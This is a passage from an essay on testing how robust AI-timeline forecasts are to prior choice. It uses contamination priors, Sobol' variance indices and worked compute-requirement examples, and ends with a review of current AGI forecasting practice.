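Contamination gives useful bounds on probabilities and medians but not on means, because the mean has no upper limit if q can put a fifth of the probability at an arbitrarily large value.

### Dividing up the variance

When a forecast has several uncertain inputs, analysts often ask which one matters most. Variance-based indices, also called Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the output among the inputs, as *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) explains. The main index for an input X is

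Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance in the output Y that would disappear, on average, if one learned X.

Suppose the exponent of the required computation and the annual growth in effective compute both have uniform priors, the first between 25 and 43 and the second between 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude. The requirement then accounts for 95% of the variance in the number of years until training runs reach it, and growth accounts for 4%. If the growth prior is widened to between 0.3 and 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the shares become 59% and 30%. These shares are Sobol' indices, and *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) examines how such indices depend on the priors.

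Variance is a poor summary when the output has a heavy tail, because squaring gives enormous weight to the largest values. For example, if the output is the product of two independent lognormal factors with standard deviations of one and two orders of magnitude, the factors account for 20% and 80% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, the wider factor accounts for 0.5% of the variance and the narrower one for almost none, while 99.5% comes from their interaction. An analyst who looked only at the main indices, which exclude interactions, would conclude that neither factor mattered.

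Simulation also can't estimate those ordinary-scale figures. Half of the wider factor's mean square comes from values more than nine standard deviations above its median on the logarithmic scale, and a million random draws would almost certainly include none of them. The estimated variance would depend on the few largest draws. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) warns of this problem for highly skewed outputs and small samples. If the output is Pareto with a of 2 or less, its variance is infinite and its Sobol' indices don't exist.

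A heavy tail can also change the ranking of the inputs. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), the variance-based index rated wind speed far more important than humidity in one part of the model, but two of the three measures that compare whole distributions ranked humidity first. Wind speed caused the heavy tail, which accounted for almost all of the variance.

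The simplest remedy is to analyze the logarithm of the output, or a yes-or-no outcome such as whether AGI arrives by 2040, whose variance can't exceed one quarter. An analyst who cares about extreme outcomes can use the methods in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016), which measure how a chosen percentile responds to each input.

### A full test of one forecast

Suppose a forecaster's prior on the computation required for transformative AI is log-uniform from 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ operations. The prior has a median of 10³⁴ and puts a probability of 22% on the first four orders of magnitude, 10²⁵ to 10²⁹.

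| Change | Chance that 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ is enough |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| upper limit of 10⁴² or 10⁴⁴ | 24% or 21% |
| lower limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ | 21% or 18% |
| upper limit of 10⁶³ | 11% |
| lognormal centred on 10³³, cut off below 10²⁵ | 17% |
| lognormal centred on 10³⁴ | 12% |
| 20% contamination | 18% to 38% |

Both lognormal priors are cut off at 10⁴³. The first is the bell curve from the earlier discussion of training computation, and the second has 95% of its probability between 10²⁵ and 10⁴³. Forecasters could easily treat the two as the same prior, but the results differ by five percentage points, which is also the difference between the results from the first lognormal and the log-uniform.

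The 22% is spread evenly over the four orders of magnitude, at 5.6% each. Under the first lognormal, the contributions rise from 2.9% for the lowest to 5.8% for the highest. A forecaster interested only in runs of up to 10²⁷ operations would therefore get 7% from the lognormal and 11% from the other prior, a larger relative gap than for the full interval.

The prior also has to fit what has already happened. A log-uniform prior starting at 10¹⁷ operations would have given a 31% chance that training runs of up to 10²⁵ operations would be enough. Those runs failed, which had a 69% chance under that prior, so the prior passes, although this test is easy to pass.

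The Bayes factor shows how little the evidence contributes. If a failed run rules out only the amounts already tried, the failures are equally probable whether the requirement is 10²⁷ or 10⁴⁰ operations, and the factor is 1. Under Epoch AI's model of random arrivals, the failures are 1.3 times as probable if the yearly rate of success reaches one at 10²⁹ operations as they are if it reaches one at 10²⁷. The probability of the interval under that model was 15%, so the choice of likelihood matters about as much as the choice between a lognormal and a log-uniform prior.

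The 18% in the contamination row is 0.8 × 22%, and the 38% adds the full 20%, as if all of the contamination fell in the interval. The 20% is arbitrary, so a useful further test is to find how much contamination would overturn a conclusion. The chance could reach 50% if ε were 36%, but could fall to 5% only if ε were 78%. Applying 20% contamination to the lowest figure in the table, 11%, gives a range from 8% to 28%.

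Across these priors, the chance that the next four orders of magnitude will be enough ranges from about 8% to 38%, so there is a real chance that they will be enough, but they are more likely than not to fall short. The forecaster can't defend the second digit of 22%, or even a claim that the chance is above one in five. The median is more sensitive to the prior, ranging from 6 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³⁶ with 20% contamination and rising to 10⁴⁴ if the upper limit is 10⁶³.

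### Whether the tests demand too much

None of this would persuade someone whose prior is uniform in the number of operations, which gives the interval a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴. More generally, some prior will overturn almost any conclusion. Pericchi notes that if every possible prior is allowed, the posterior probability can usually be anything from 0 to 1.

Stating a few beliefs may not narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose the forecaster specifies only that the requirement has a 22% probability of lying between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations then fails. The chance that the requirement lies between 10²⁷ and 10³¹ can now be anything from 0 to 100%, because the prior could have put all, some or none of its weight there. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove a much more general result. If the analyst fixes only finitely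 many features of the prior and leaves everything else free, then under broad conditions the bounds on the answer are as wide as possible. But the answer is robust when the allowed priors differ only in a finite number of parameters.

One reply is to exclude priors that nobody holds. Berger's own standard, which Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes, requires an answer to hold approximately for "any reasonable sampling model and prior distribution". Beliefs about shape can do much of the work. Sivaganesan and Berger calculated the limits when the contamination must have a single peak. For the lognormal prior centred on 10³⁴, with a fifth of it in doubt, the effect is large:

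| Allowed contamination | Chance that 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ is enough |
|---|---|
| anything | 10% to 30% |
| single peak at 10³⁴ | 10% to 18% |
| single peak at 10³⁴, and symmetric in the exponent | 10% to 14% |

The narrower range is justified only if the forecaster really believes that the most likely requirement is near 10³⁴. Otherwise, the restriction itself makes the estimate overconfident again. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method for certifying safety-critical software, guards against this by requiring assessors to justify each belief before they use it.

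The other response is to check only whether the decision changes. Suppose preparing for transformative AI would cost a government 5% of what the preparation would be worth if the next four orders of magnitude were enough. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that they are enough is above 5%, as it is in every row of the first table. If the cost were 25%, preparing would not be worthwhile in most rows but would be at the top of the contamination range, so the forecaster would have to narrow the prior or look for more evidence.

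*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) distinguishes a robust decision from a robust estimate of what the decision will achieve. If preparing costs 5% of the possible benefit, the net gain is 13% of that benefit when the chance is 18%, and 33% when it is 38%. The government should prepare in both cases, but that doesn't determine how much more it should be willing to pay.

Testing a decision by varying the posterior slightly can also make the decision seem more robust than it is. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) points out that if the posterior is very concentrated, small variations hardly move it, even when the model is badly wrong. The engineers who were certain that the average life couldn't exceed a million hours would have passed such a test, even though they were wrong by a factor of ten.

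Together the two replies seem to me adequate for most purposes, though only because they give up the idea of robustness against every prior.

 A conclusion that fails only under priors nobody would defend is robust enough to act on.

### Current practice in AI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting, published in April 2026 for the research organisation RAND, describes a field that rarely does this kind of testing. They call compute-based models' sensitivity to their parameters "extreme", because modest changes to the brain's assumed efficiency can move the date forecast by Cotra's biological anchors model by decades. They found that no independent group had systematically replicated or stress-tested that model or Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take over AI research. They rate the growth of training computation as a highly robust signal and specific dates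 as a weak one.

The review is limited because it is not a systematic survey of the literature and language models wrote most of the first draft, though the researchers checked and revised it. It also treats the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. That argument is weaker because, as the review warns elsewhere, forecasters share social networks and can make correlated errors.

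Some forecasters test their own models. Kwa varied the inputs to his model of research automation one at a time, and Davidson and Houlden reran theirs with a more distant limit on software progress after a reader questioned it. These checks are useful, but the person who built the model usually chose the ranges, and varying one input at a time can't show how the result changes when several inputs are wrong together. Sarma and colleagues want open sensitivity analyses, and they also want outside teams to build rival models with different structures and look for scenarios in which the predictions fail.

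For policy, they test whether the decision changes. They argue that, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments should build the expertise to evaluate AI systems, but that strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it is close. They also propose a public record of the parameter choices in each leading model, so that readers who disagree with an assumption could replace it and see how much the estimated date changes.
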